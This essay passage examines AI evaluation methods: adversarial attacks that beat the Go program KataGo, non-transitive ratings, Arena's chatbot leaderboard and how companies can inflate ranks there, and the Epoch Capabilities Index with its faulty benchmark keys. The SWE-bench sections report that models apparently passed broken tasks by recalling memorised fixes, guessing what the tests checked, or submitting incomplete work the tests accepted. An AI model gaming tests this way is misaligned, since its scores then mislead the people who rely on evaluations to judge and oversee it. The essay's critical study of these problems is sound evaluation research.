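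The defences helped. After nine rounds KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against, and one of the new adversaries hardly ever won when KataGo searched 4,096 positions. But KataGo didn't learn to handle rings in general. The rings in successive rounds look nearly the same to a person and are equally easy for a person to defend against, yet each new variation worked against KataGo. The vision transformer even lost 2.5% of its games to Wang's original adversary, which had never played against it. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that plays only opponents with its own habits may never need to learn to handle rings.

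The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. Ke's remarks suggest that players still thought the weakness was real two years later, but the remarks don't include a win rate against a current version.

### Cycles among players

KataGo beats a novice, the novice beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. No single rating per player can describe these non-transitive results, because the player with the highest rating would still lose to one of the other two.

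Such a cycle can also occur among programs alone. When KataGo played without search, the adversary that exploited passing won 99.9% of games against the newest network but only about 22% against an older, weaker one. The adversary had adapted too closely to the opponent it trained against.

Suppose players A, B and C form a cycle. Each pair plays 100 games, and A wins 80 against B, B wins 80 against C, and C wins 80 against A. Each player has then won 100 games out of 200. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry strengths must predict each player's total wins correctly, so a rating program gives all three the same rating.

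| Pairing | Actual score | Score predicted from the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 80% | 50% |
| B against C | 80% | 50% |
| C against A | 80% | 50% |

Every prediction is wrong by 30 percentage points, and more games would not help.

The ratings also depend on which other programs are in the pool. Suppose somebody adds nine copies of B, and every pair again plays 100 games. A now has ten opponents it usually beats, and C has ten it usually loses to. The best fit puts A about 350 points above C and predicts that A will score 88% against C, although C wins four out of five games between them. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) makes the same criticism of any rating based on average performance. A large pool of similar programs can therefore hide a weakness that one unusual opponent would expose.

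### More than one number per player

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), by David Balduzzi and colleagues, proposes a multidimensional Elo rating. In its simplest form, each player $i$ has an ordinary rating $R_i$ and two further numbers, $u_i$ and $v_i$. The Elo formula stays the same, except that the difference $R_i - R_j$ becomes

$$R_i - R_j + (u_i v_j - v_i u_j)$$

The term in brackets changes sign when the players swap places, so whatever one player gains from it the other loses. It can favour A against B, B against C and C against A all at once. For the three players above, give everyone the same $R$ and use these values:

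| Player | $u$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7 | 0 |
| B | −8.3 | 14.4 |
| C | −8.3 | −14.4 |

For A against B, the bracket is 16.7 × 14.4 − 0 × (−8.3), or about 240. The other two pairings give the same result apart from rounding. A 240-point lead means a score of 80%, so all three predictions are now right.

Nine numbers can easily fit three results, so that success is not impressive by itself. The method becomes useful when many players share the same pattern, because a few games are then enough to place a new player within it. Balduzzi and colleagues demonstrated the method on versions of AlphaGo. However, it can learn the pattern only from results. No analysis of KataGo's ordinary games could have shown that it would lose to the ring attack, because nobody had yet played that way against it consistently.

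The same work deals with copies through a method called Nash averaging. Suppose two people each secretly choose a player from the pool to represent them. In the long run, neither can do better than to choose at random with certain probabilities, known as a Nash equilibrium. A player's rating is its expected result against an opponent chosen with those probabilities. Ten copies of B share the probability that one B would have had, so adding them doesn't change the ratings. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) extends this protection against copies to games with more than two players or without a strict winner and loser.

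Nash averaging gives KataGo, the adversary and the novice equal ratings. Each beats one of the other two and loses to the third, so the equilibrium includes all three. Equal ratings are reasonable for someone whose opponent may choose any of the three, but they are not much use to someone looking for a strong practice partner, for whom KataGo is obviously better than the novice.

### Where cycles are most common

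Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that cycles are most common among players of middling strength. They picture a game as a spinning top whose height represents playing strength and whose width represents the amount of cycling. The top is widest around the middle and narrows towards the tip, where the best players are. They prove that a broad class of games has this structure and test for it in nine games.

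Researchers measure the width by finding the group of players that make up the Nash equilibrium of the whole pool, removing them, and repeating this with those who remain. A large group means that many players of similar standing beat one another in cycles. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in chess. *JiangJun* (2023) found it in more than 10,000 online games of xiangqi (Chinese chess), with the most cycling between about 40% and 60% of the way up the scale.

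An intuitive explanation is that beginners lose in much the same way to everybody and the best players have an answer to every style, while players in between can be strong in some kinds of position and weak in others. If so, a single number per player would work best for the strongest players, which would help anyone rating superhuman programs.

KataGo's losses to weak opponents seem to contradict the spinning-top model, as Wang and colleagues point out. But the model has cycles of strategies that beat one another becoming rarer towards perfect play, and a program can be far better than every human without being close to perfect. A perfect player would not fall for the ring attack, so KataGo must be further from perfect play than its rating suggested. The studies of human games could not have revealed this either, because they include only styles that people play.

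### The worst case

KataGo's rating correctly predicted that it would beat almost anyone who played normal Go. But a rating describes average results against a particular group of opponents, and a weakness that few of them exploit barely changes that average. Suppose KataGo scores 90% against its usual opponents, and one opponent in 1,000 starts using the ring attack and wins 97% of the time. KataGo's average score falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and its rating falls by about two points. Yet anyone who chose to play the ring attack as well as that opponent would still beat KataGo 97% of the time.

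In game theory, a player's exploitability is how much the best possible opponent could gain against it. Researchers can calculate this exactly in some small games, but not in Go. A trained adversary gives only a minimum estimate, since a better one might win more often. If every attempt to train a winning adversary fails, that is encouraging but doesn't prove none exists. KataGo had been public for about three years, and many professionals had used it, before anyone showed that the ring attack worked reliably.

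Tseng and colleagues suggest measuring robustness partly by how much computing it takes to train a successful adversary. Wang and colleagues reached a 94% win rate against the 2022 version of KataGo with computing equal to about 1,200 days on one Nvidia V100 chip. They roughly extrapolate that reaching 90% against the May 2023 version would take about 10,000 days. On that measure, Wu's extra training made KataGo roughly eight times as hard to exploit, an improvement that would barely show in its ordinary rating. But the measure also depends on the attackers' methods, so a better method could reduce the computing needed without any change to KataGo.

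## Arena, where people vote on chatbot answers

The program that exploited KataGo was a poor Go player, but nobody could dispute its wins, because the rules of Go decide who has won. No such rules decide which chatbot gives better advice on a cover letter or a sore knee. People on the website Arena ask a question, read two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it later became LMArena and then Arena.

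On November 22, 2026, the text list of Arena (2026) covered 9,241,799 votes and 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 1,527, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520, and the fifteenth model had 1,493. By the Elo formula, the leader's 34-point lead over the fifteenth model gives it an expected score of about 55% when the two are compared. The best models therefore look nearly equal, either because their answers are about equally good or because voters can't see the difference.

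### From votes to ratings

The two models answer anonymously, and the user chooses the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both bad". The names then appear, and later votes don't count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Ties have made up more than a third of the votes in some collections. Arena's software counts either a tie or "both bad" as half a win for each model, as ordinary Elo does with draws.

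Arena at first updated its ratings after every vote. These ratings were unstable, so the research group that ran the site instead calculated them from 1,000 random orderings of the votes, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023). Arena now fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once, so its prediction for each vote depends on $\beta_L-\beta_R$, the difference in strength between the left-hand and right-hand chatbots.

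People may prefer long, neatly formatted answers whatever they contain. To correct for this, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, replace that difference with

$$\beta_L-\beta_R+\gamma\,\frac{n_L-n_R}{n_L+n_R}$$

where $n$ is the length of each answer in tokens, or word fragments. The fraction is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. The computer finds $\gamma$ together with the strengths. If doubling an answer's length turns out to be worth 20 points, a model that always writes twice as much as its opponents gets a rating about 20 points lower than it would without the correction. Similar terms allow for headings, bold type and lists, but length matters most.

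When Li and colleagues first applied the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. The method can overcorrect, because an answer that explains its reasoning will be longer and may also be better, and researchers can't separate the two effects using votes alone. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest randomized trials.

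### A reference model from 2023

As in chess, the results determine only the differences between ratings. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes holding one model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, at 1,114 every time the ratings are recalculated. Mixtral came out in December 2023, and in November 2026 it was 360th on the list. If Arena still uses this anchor, Gemini 4 Carbon is 413 points above it and has an expected score of about 92% against it. The scale has no link to human ability, because people on Arena judge the answers but don't compete.

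The anchor fixes Mixtral's rating, but what that rating means can still change. If users start asking more questions of a kind that Mixtral answers badly, new votes will push every other model's rating up. Readers also can't compare the list with ratings calculated without the anchor, such as the 1,124 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in a sample ranking in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's introduction to its rating software.

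Arena has also changed its calculation several times, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In July 2025 it removed about 10% of all votes, which came from surplus copies of the most repeated questions, and began giving less weight to votes on frequent pairings. The reweighting widened the margins of error and produced more ties in the ranking. In September 2025 Arena started to discard votes from users whose choices looked arbitrary.

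In May 2026, Arena added its largest source of new votes to the ratings. It had been turning a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, and it now counted those votes, including ones from the previous two months. Arena found that people in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that gave the earlier answers. It added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry fit, much like the term for length.

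These new votes can't be ties, because users who don't choose a side can only skip. That may widen rating gaps. Suppose A wins 40% of the votes, B wins 27%, and 33% are ties. Counting each tie as half a win, A scores 56.5% and leads by 45 points. If the undecided third hold the same opinions but skip instead, A wins 40 votes out of 67 and leads by 68 points.

So far the published scores seem fairly steady. Between an earlier 2026 edition of Arena's list and the November one, Muse Spark 1.2 went from 1,500 to 1,493 and Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1,493 to 1,498. These shifts are much smaller than the 120 points that some engines lost on the CCRL list in January 2024, but seven points is also the gap between Arena's first and second models. Arena therefore gives each model a range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose margins of error lie entirely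 above that model's.

### How a vote differs from a chess game

| | Engine rating list | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides the result | The rules | The user who asked the question |
| Starting point | Openings that the testers choose | Whatever users ask |
| Retesting old entrants | Possible for decades | Often impossible once a company withdraws a model |
| Who chooses the entrants | Testers, mostly from released programs | Companies, often after trying several private versions |

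The questions people ask on Arena have changed a lot. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the share in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that writes good Russian would have gained from this without changing. If Arena had retired the model before the shift, its rating would still depend on the earlier, mostly English questions.

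Arena often retires models. Singh and colleagues found that it had almost stopped showing users 205 of 243 public models, although its official list of retired models had only 47. They also simulated four models with different strengths on two kinds of task, and moved most of the questions from one kind to the other halfway through. Removing one model at that point changed the final order of all four. The simulated models had extreme strengths and weaknesses (one beat another 90% of the time on the first kind of task and 20% on the second), so the effect on real ratings is probably smaller.

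Users can continue a conversation after voting. Arena then picks two new models and gives both the answer that won the previous round. About 70% of votes in LMArena's 2025 data came from first rounds. Google's Gemini models did worse in later rounds, but the drop was smaller when the previous answer had come from another Gemini model. An Arena model may therefore have to continue from an answer that suits a competitor. The CCRL avoids this sort of problem by starting chess engines from general-purpose openings.

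### Choosing which model to enter

Chess programmers try many versions privately and release the best, but the CCRL then rates that version using new games. On Arena, companies could have the site's voters rate many anonymous versions of a model and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues found 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google, by asking the anonymous models who had made them. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models also compete on Arena.

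Picking the highest score among several versions exaggerates a model's strength even if the versions are identical, because the winner is probably the luckiest. Singh and colleagues put the gain in their simulation at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these numbers depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions vary. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in.

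That estimate is plausible for identical versions. With a third of the votes tied, a rating based on 3,000 votes has a typical random error of about 5 points, and the luckiest of 50 versions will be rated about 12 points too high, or about 2.25 times the typical error. But the versions usually differ. If their true Arena ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 27 will be about 40 points above the average, and new votes won't remove that lead.

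LMArena thinks it is good for companies to find their best model this way. I agree only if the version that Arena's voters like best is also the best for other purposes, and Llama 4 suggests it may not be. An experimental version ranked ninth in Arena-Rank's sample. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said in an interview that Meta had not tuned the released version for Arena, "so it's further down" (quoted in Willison, 2025). That version, Llama 4 Maverick, ranked 260th in November 2026.

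Singh and colleagues tested the effect of multiple entries by submitting the same small image-reading model twice. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. The difference is well within chance. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap is harder to attribute to chance, though it is only a little over twice its standard error.

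The dispute over data is harder to settle. Single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons on their busiest days, while the figure for Reka, a small company, never exceeded 3.3%. More appearances make a model's rating more precise and give its company more of users' questions. Google received an estimated 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together accounted for 29.7%. LMArena says that it showed the best models more often, whichever company made them, to give users a better experience.

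To measure how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of it and compared them with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena questions.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena questions | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a gain of about 200 Elo points, while the score on the general test fell slightly. LMArena pointed out that another AI model judged these answers, so the experiment didn't measure success with Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues chose this question set because its rankings closely match Arena's. But the rankings may not match for a model trained on similar questions, which may have learned what kinds of answers the judge rates highly. The experiment is good evidence that a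 model can gain a lot on one kind of question without improving generally, but the size of the gain on Arena itself is uncertain.

Since September 2025, Arena has marked the scores of models it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which deals with scores that were high by luck. But Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several private versions, see the results and withdraw any they don't want. Singh and colleagues had asked for the scores of all tested versions to be public.

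### When voters can't tell which answer is better

Suppose that model A really gives the better answer to 90% of questions. Only a share $q$ of voters can recognise the better answer, and the rest choose at random. A gets 90% of the informed votes and half of the others, so its measured win rate is

$$0.9q + 0.5(1-q) = 0.5 + 0.4q$$

or $50+40q$ percent. With a true win rate of $p$ instead of 90%, the measured rate is $0.5+q(p-0.5)$.

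| Share of votes that follow quality | Measured win rate | Measured rating gap | Largest gap possible, if A is always better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 382 | No limit |
| 75% | 80% | 241 | 338 |
| 50% | 70% | 147 | 191 |
| 25% | 60% | 70 | 89 |
| 10% | 54% | 28 | 35 |
| 0% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

A's real advantage is the same in every row. More votes would make the measured gap more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 382. Voters who choose a tie when unsure have the same average effect, because a tie also gives each model half a win.

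The last column shows that if only one vote in ten followed quality, a model that always gave the better answer would lead by 35 points. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the fifteenth model on Arena's list by 34. Nobody has shown that $q$ is close to that low, but the ratings alone can't rule it out. They depend only on the product $q(p-0.5)$, so a small difference in quality that everyone notices can produce the same ratings as a large one that few people notice.

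This could make progress seem to slow down. Suppose each new model really beats the previous one on 64% of questions, a gap of 100 points. If 80% of votes follow quality, the measured gap is 79 points. If later models are so good that only 20% do, it is about 20 points. (Draws squeeze the top of the CCRL list too, but there the rules still identify every win correctly.)

Random votes leave the order of the models intact, as do a weak engine's independent mistakes in judging chess moves. But uninformed voters may instead prefer the more confident or flattering answer. If 30% of them vote for A and 70% for B, A's measured win rate is $0.9q+0.3(1-q)$. When $q$ is less than a third, this falls below 50% and B, the weaker model, gets the higher rating. Arena's correction for length and formatting removes some of this effect, but counting words or headings doesn't measure misplaced confidence.

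A tester could estimate $q$ by including pairs in which the better answer is already known, such as a correct proof and a copy with a hidden error. If voters choose correctly 70% of the time, $q$ is 0.4, because 40% recognise the right answer and half of the other 60% guess it. The tester could then divide each measured lead over 50% by 0.4 to recover the real lead. However, this division also multiplies sampling error by 2.5, and voters who can spot a planted mistake may still miss differences between two excellent real answers.

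Arena's findings show that some votes don't follow quality. Answers on the left side of the screen had an advantage in the converted chats, though position should make no difference to a careful voter. The filter for arbitrary voters also suggests that some votes don't follow quality, but neither finding gives a value for $q$.

Models with nearly equal Arena scores can differ widely on other tests. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored 1,503 on the November text list, and Claude Fable 5.2, released nine months later, scored 1,502. On an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, Opus 4.6 scores about 156 and Fable 5.2 scores 174, a large difference on that scale. (The Opus 4.6 figures come from slightly different settings.) Perhaps voters can't recognise Fable's better answers. Most everyday questions may also be too easy to reveal any difference, in which case the two models' answers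 are equally good and better voters wouldn't help.

### Harder questions and finished work

In November 2025 Arena introduced a separate ranking, Arena Expert, based on the 5.5% of questions that require the most specialised knowledge and reasoning. Arena reports that these questions separate models more sharply than its older set of hard questions, which included about a third of the total. This supports the idea that easy questions account for part of the squeeze. However, Arena doesn't select voters for expertise, so someone who asks a difficult medical question may be a doctor or a patient who can't check the reply.

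Arena also ranks models separately in eight occupational fields. In the software and IT ranking of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Claude Opus 4.6 by 12 points, compared with 24 in the overall ranking, and led the small model Granite 4.1 8B by 197, compared with 222. The top 15 models in software and IT were within 22 points of one another. These two leads were smaller than in the overall ranking even though users can run the code they receive, which might be expected to make differences clearer. Perhaps few users run the code before they vote, or perhaps the leading models all solve the problems that people bring. The ranking can't show which explanation is right either.

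Arena launched Agent Arena in June 2026, which relies less on people's opinions of an answer. It rates models on longer tasks by what happens during the work, such as whether users download the resulting files, complain or have to ask again, and whether the model's commands fail. A failed command is much easier to recognise than a subtly wrong answer, but choosing what to count is still difficult. One measure originally gave models credit for correcting a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score. In September 2026, Arena changed the measure to give credit for getting things right the first time.

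Another measure counted how quickly a model recovered from a failed command and ignored sessions in which nothing failed. In October Arena replaced it with the number of failures per command, and many models' positions changed. Arena also began using an AI model to decide which failures were the agent's fault, because its simple rules had counted empty searches as errors and missed some real errors. None of these measures depends on a user choosing between two answers, but some still depend on what the user notices, and someone who downloads a report with a hidden error will have no reason to complain.

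## The Epoch Capabilities Index, which joins many benchmarks into one scale

Arena's ratings depend on voters recognising the better answer. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a set way of marking them, does not need voters. But benchmarks tend to reach saturation, where all the leading models get nearly full marks, within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Today's leading models have saturated tests that suited the models of 2023, and the 2023 models would have scored zero on a test hard enough for today's, so neither test can measure the gap between the two generations.

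The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks to estimate that distance, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It works much like a rating list for players, with benchmarks as the models' opponents.

### Models and benchmarks on one scale

Each model has a capability $C$. Each benchmark has a difficulty $D$ on the same scale and a slope $\alpha$. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score as

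$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

This is the Elo formula with the benchmark as the opponent and the score as the model's share of the points. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Elo uses the same slope for every pair of players, but here each benchmark has its own. The table compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML asks models to write machine-learning programs for unusual data, and ARC-AGI consists of abstract visual puzzles. The first three rows come from Epoch, and the last follows from the formula.

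| Model's ECI | WeirdML, slope 0.08 | ARC-AGI, slope 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 174 | 91% | over 99% |

ARC-AGI separates models of similar ability better than WeirdML does, but only over a narrow range. A model needs to gain about 13 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, compared with 35 on WeirdML.

A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores, without using a model's release date, its maker or the computing power behind it. The method costs little because it uses existing scores. The formula can't include Arena's ratings because it needs scores between 0 and 100%.

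### Comparing models that took different tests

Suppose model A has taken only test X, model C has taken only test Y, and model B has taken both. Both tests have a slope of 0.1.

| | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | – |
| Model B | 73% | 27% |
| Model C | – | 50% |

Turned round, the formula converts a score $s$ into a distance:

$$C-D=\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

B's score of 73% on X gives a logarithm of about 1, and dividing by 0.1 puts B 10 points above X. B's score of 27% on Y puts B 10 points below Y. A is level with X and C is level with Y, so C is 20 points above A. The model also predicts the missing scores, 12% for A on Y and 88% for C on X, and anyone who still has access to A and C can check these predictions.

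The comparison between A and C depends entirely on B. If B's developer had trained it on questions resembling those in X, and it scored 82% instead of 73%, C's lead over A would grow from 20 points to 25, although neither A nor C had changed. The real index has many such links, so one bad result distorts the scale less, but the risk is the same as with the chains of shared opponents that connect people to chess engines.

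The example also assumes the slopes are known. If Y's slope were 0.2, B would be only 5 points below Y and C's lead over A would be 15. Calculating the ratio of the slopes requires at least two models scored on both benchmarks. If the gap between two models, measured by the logarithm in the formula, is twice as large on Y as on X, then Y's slope is twice X's.

Examination boards have dealt with this problem for decades, and the statistical method behind the ECI, item response theory, comes from educational testing. Suppose last year's pupils averaged 60% on their exam and this year's averaged 60% on a different one. The two exams shared 20 questions, on which last year's pupils scored 50% and this year's 60%. This year's pupils were evidently stronger, so their exam must have been harder, and a mark of 60% on it should count for more. Examiners call this adjustment equating. It goes wrong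 if the shared questions leak, because this year's pupils then look stronger than they are.

Equating tests is easier with models than with pupils in one respect, since a model can take 40 tests without getting tired, but it is harder in others. An exam board may have thousands of pupils and hundreds of questions, while Epoch has about 240 models and 41 benchmarks, with many of the combinations missing. Boards also usually equate papers of similar difficulty, whereas the ECI is more like an attempt to put primary-school and university tests on one scale by way of all the classes in between. Specialists call this vertical scaling, and different methods can give different answers about whether children's progress speeds up or slows down as they get older.

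### Two anchors

As with Elo ratings, adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves them unchanged. An engine list needs only one anchor because the constant 400 in the Elo formula fixes the size of a point, but the ECI needs two. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models.

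When Epoch AI launched the index, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* described a rough plan to keep these values as new benchmarks arrived. Epoch now says it may revisit them.

An error in one anchor affects the whole scale. Anthropic calculates a version of the index for its own use, and *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports that Anthropic first assigned 130 to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the October 2024 update, which Epoch rates at 134.3. If GPT-5 stayed at 150, the mistake would widen the gap between the two models from 15.7 points to 20 and stretch every other gap by the same 27%, so a model at 160 would appear at 162.7. Anthropic corrected the error when it released Claude Opus 4.7.

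The two anchors keep their values when Epoch adds results, but every other model's score can change. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150.0 in the September 1, 2026 data and 152 in November, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 146.9 to 148 over the same period, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 153. Nobody had changed these models. The shifts could come from new test results or from a new way of fitting the data, which Epoch seems to have adopted at about that time.

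Scores also become less certain further from the anchors. In September, Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5.1, which scores almost the same as GPT-5, was 148.6 to 150.8. The interval for Claude Fable 5 was nearly three times as wide, at 159.3 to 165.8. ProPakistani reported in June that Fable 5 had taken the record from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, 161 to 160. The two models' September intervals overlap almost completely, so the index could not show which was better.

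### The score of 174

In its November 11, 2026 newsletter, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra's previous record. Within a week, Epoch found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2. The November page for Opus 4.5 lists the highest score as 173, so the top score has probably already changed by a point.

The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For earlier kinds of model, the rate was 6 points a year. Extending the 14-point trend gives 168.0 for mid-November 2026, so Fable 5.2 was six points, or about five months, ahead of the trend. Epoch AI had calculated a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.05 for a record-setting model at that date. The new record is just inside that range, so on its own it is only weak evidence that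 progress has sped up again.

Fable 5.2, at 174, is also further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 20 points between those two anchor models set the scale's unit, and Fable 5.2's score extends the scale another 24 points beyond GPT-5. That extension depends on benchmarks that are still hard for the newest models.

### Running out of hard tests

Ratings become infinite when a player wins every game, and a model that gets full marks causes the same problem. Epoch treats a score of 100% as 99.9% and leaves out any model that doesn't have at least four scores between 10% and 90%. So the index can rate the best model only while at least four benchmarks are neither too easy nor too hard for it.

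That margin may be getting thin. The Opus 4.5 page lists the best score by any model on seven benchmarks. Four are above 90%, and a fifth, a set of puzzle games, is at exactly 90%. The other two are chess puzzles, at 79%, and SWE-bench Verified, a programming test with serious faults, at 83%. Epoch uses many other benchmarks, so these seven are only a sample.

A benchmark loses most of its value well before the best score reaches 100%. In Epoch's model the random error in a score is proportional to $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$, while the gain in score from one extra point of capability is proportional to $s(1-s)$. The error in the estimated capability is therefore proportional to

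$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}}$$

This is 2 at a score of 50% and 6.5 at 97.6%. Averaging reduces error only with the square root of the number of results, so it would take about 11 benchmarks at 97.6% to locate a model as precisely as one similar benchmark at 50%.

FrontierMath shows how quickly this can happen. More than 60 mathematicians helped write its problems, which typically take specialists hours or days. No model could solve more than 2% of them when Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) introduced the benchmark in *FrontierMath*. Epoch later added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% by mid-2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier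 saturated, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI. The best score in November was 100%.

After a revision in June 2026, Tier 4 has 43 problems. Two are public, and Epoch normally tests models on the other 41, so a score of 97.6% means 40 correct answers. With a slope of 0.1, going from 20 correct answers to 21 corresponds to one ECI point. Going from 39 to 40, which could take just one lucky answer, corresponds to seven points, or half a year of progress at the recent rate.

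A replacement benchmark has to be hard, but not so hard that every existing model scores zero, because then no scores link it to the older benchmarks. If only the two or three newest models score above 10%, the estimates of its difficulty and slope depend on those few models, and any error in the estimates carries over to the scores of later models.

### Wrong answers in the key

The harder a test's questions are, the harder it is for its writers to mark them correctly. When FrontierMath launched, second reviews found errors in about 5% of problems, and Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* cites an early estimate of 7%. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June revision addressed errors in 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports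 that the revision corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, a total of 38%. The expert reviewers had missed most of the errors.

Even the 5% error rate that the reviewers first found would distort the top of the scale. If one in 20 answers in the key is wrong, a perfect model scores 95%. The table shows the effect for a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, assuming that no model gives the same wrong answer as the key.

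| Model's true lead over the benchmark | Share it really solves | Score with 5% of the key wrong | Lead implied by that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 47.5% | −1 |
| 10 | 73% | 69% | 8 |
| 20 | 88% | 84% | 16 |
| 30 | 95% | 90.5% | 23 |
| 40 | 98% | 93% | 26 |
| 50 | 99% | 94% | 28 |
| No limit | 100% | 95% | 29 |

No model can appear more than 29 points above this benchmark, because errors in the answer key cap scores at 95%. If 38% of the key were wrong, as it may have been in the first version of Tier 4, the limit would be about 5 points. The errors also make progress look slower than it is. A model whose true lead over the benchmark grows from 40 points to 50 gains only 2 points on the measured scale. In practice, the fit would partly compensate by giving the benchmark a higher difficulty or a gentler slope, but no combination of difficulty and slope produces a curve that levels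 off at 95%. Epoch's formula lacks the separate ceiling for each question that some statistical models for school tests include.

SWE-bench Verified may already have reached such a ceiling. It has 500 problems from real software projects, and a program marks each solution by running hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but the problem description never mentioned that name, so correct solutions that used another name failed. Other tests checked for features that the problem descriptions did not specify.

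The benchmark has 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the total. A model that solved everything else would score 83.6%, and the best score Epoch lists is 83%, though the comparison is approximate because Epoch runs only 484 of the 500 problems. A model could exceed 83.6% if it saw the original fixes in training, because it may then know which names the tests expect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and for one of them it recalled, in its written reasoning, the software release that had introduced the required setting. OpenAI found that models from three companies, including its own, could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts. Near 83.6%, a higher score may therefore come from better programming or a better memory of the answers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed".

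Marking can also be too lenient. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review solutions that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of them (METR, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026; a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program).

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. If every broken task were impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%, so models must have passed some of them by guessing what the tests checked for, remembering the answer, or submitting incomplete work that the tests accepted.

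A benchmark doesn't need an answer key if a proof checker can verify the solutions. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* presents a benchmark of 68 open mathematical problems whose solutions a computer can verify in the Lean language. Fifty of the formal statements came from an existing Google project, and Epoch had AI write the other 18, which it warns may contain errors.

### Are equal steps equal?

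Even with perfect marking, it isn't clear that a gain from 160 to 170 represents as much progress as a gain from 130 to 140. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a 10-point jump should be equally "impressive" anywhere on it. Critics of such scales reply that the equal steps come from the choice of curve. They argue that the scores show which of two models did better, but the distance between the models depends on the formula.

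Epoch's formula uses the conventional logistic curve, but a normal distribution gives an S-curve that looks almost the same in the middle. The table shows the capability gain each curve implies, with the gain from 50% to 90% set to 1.

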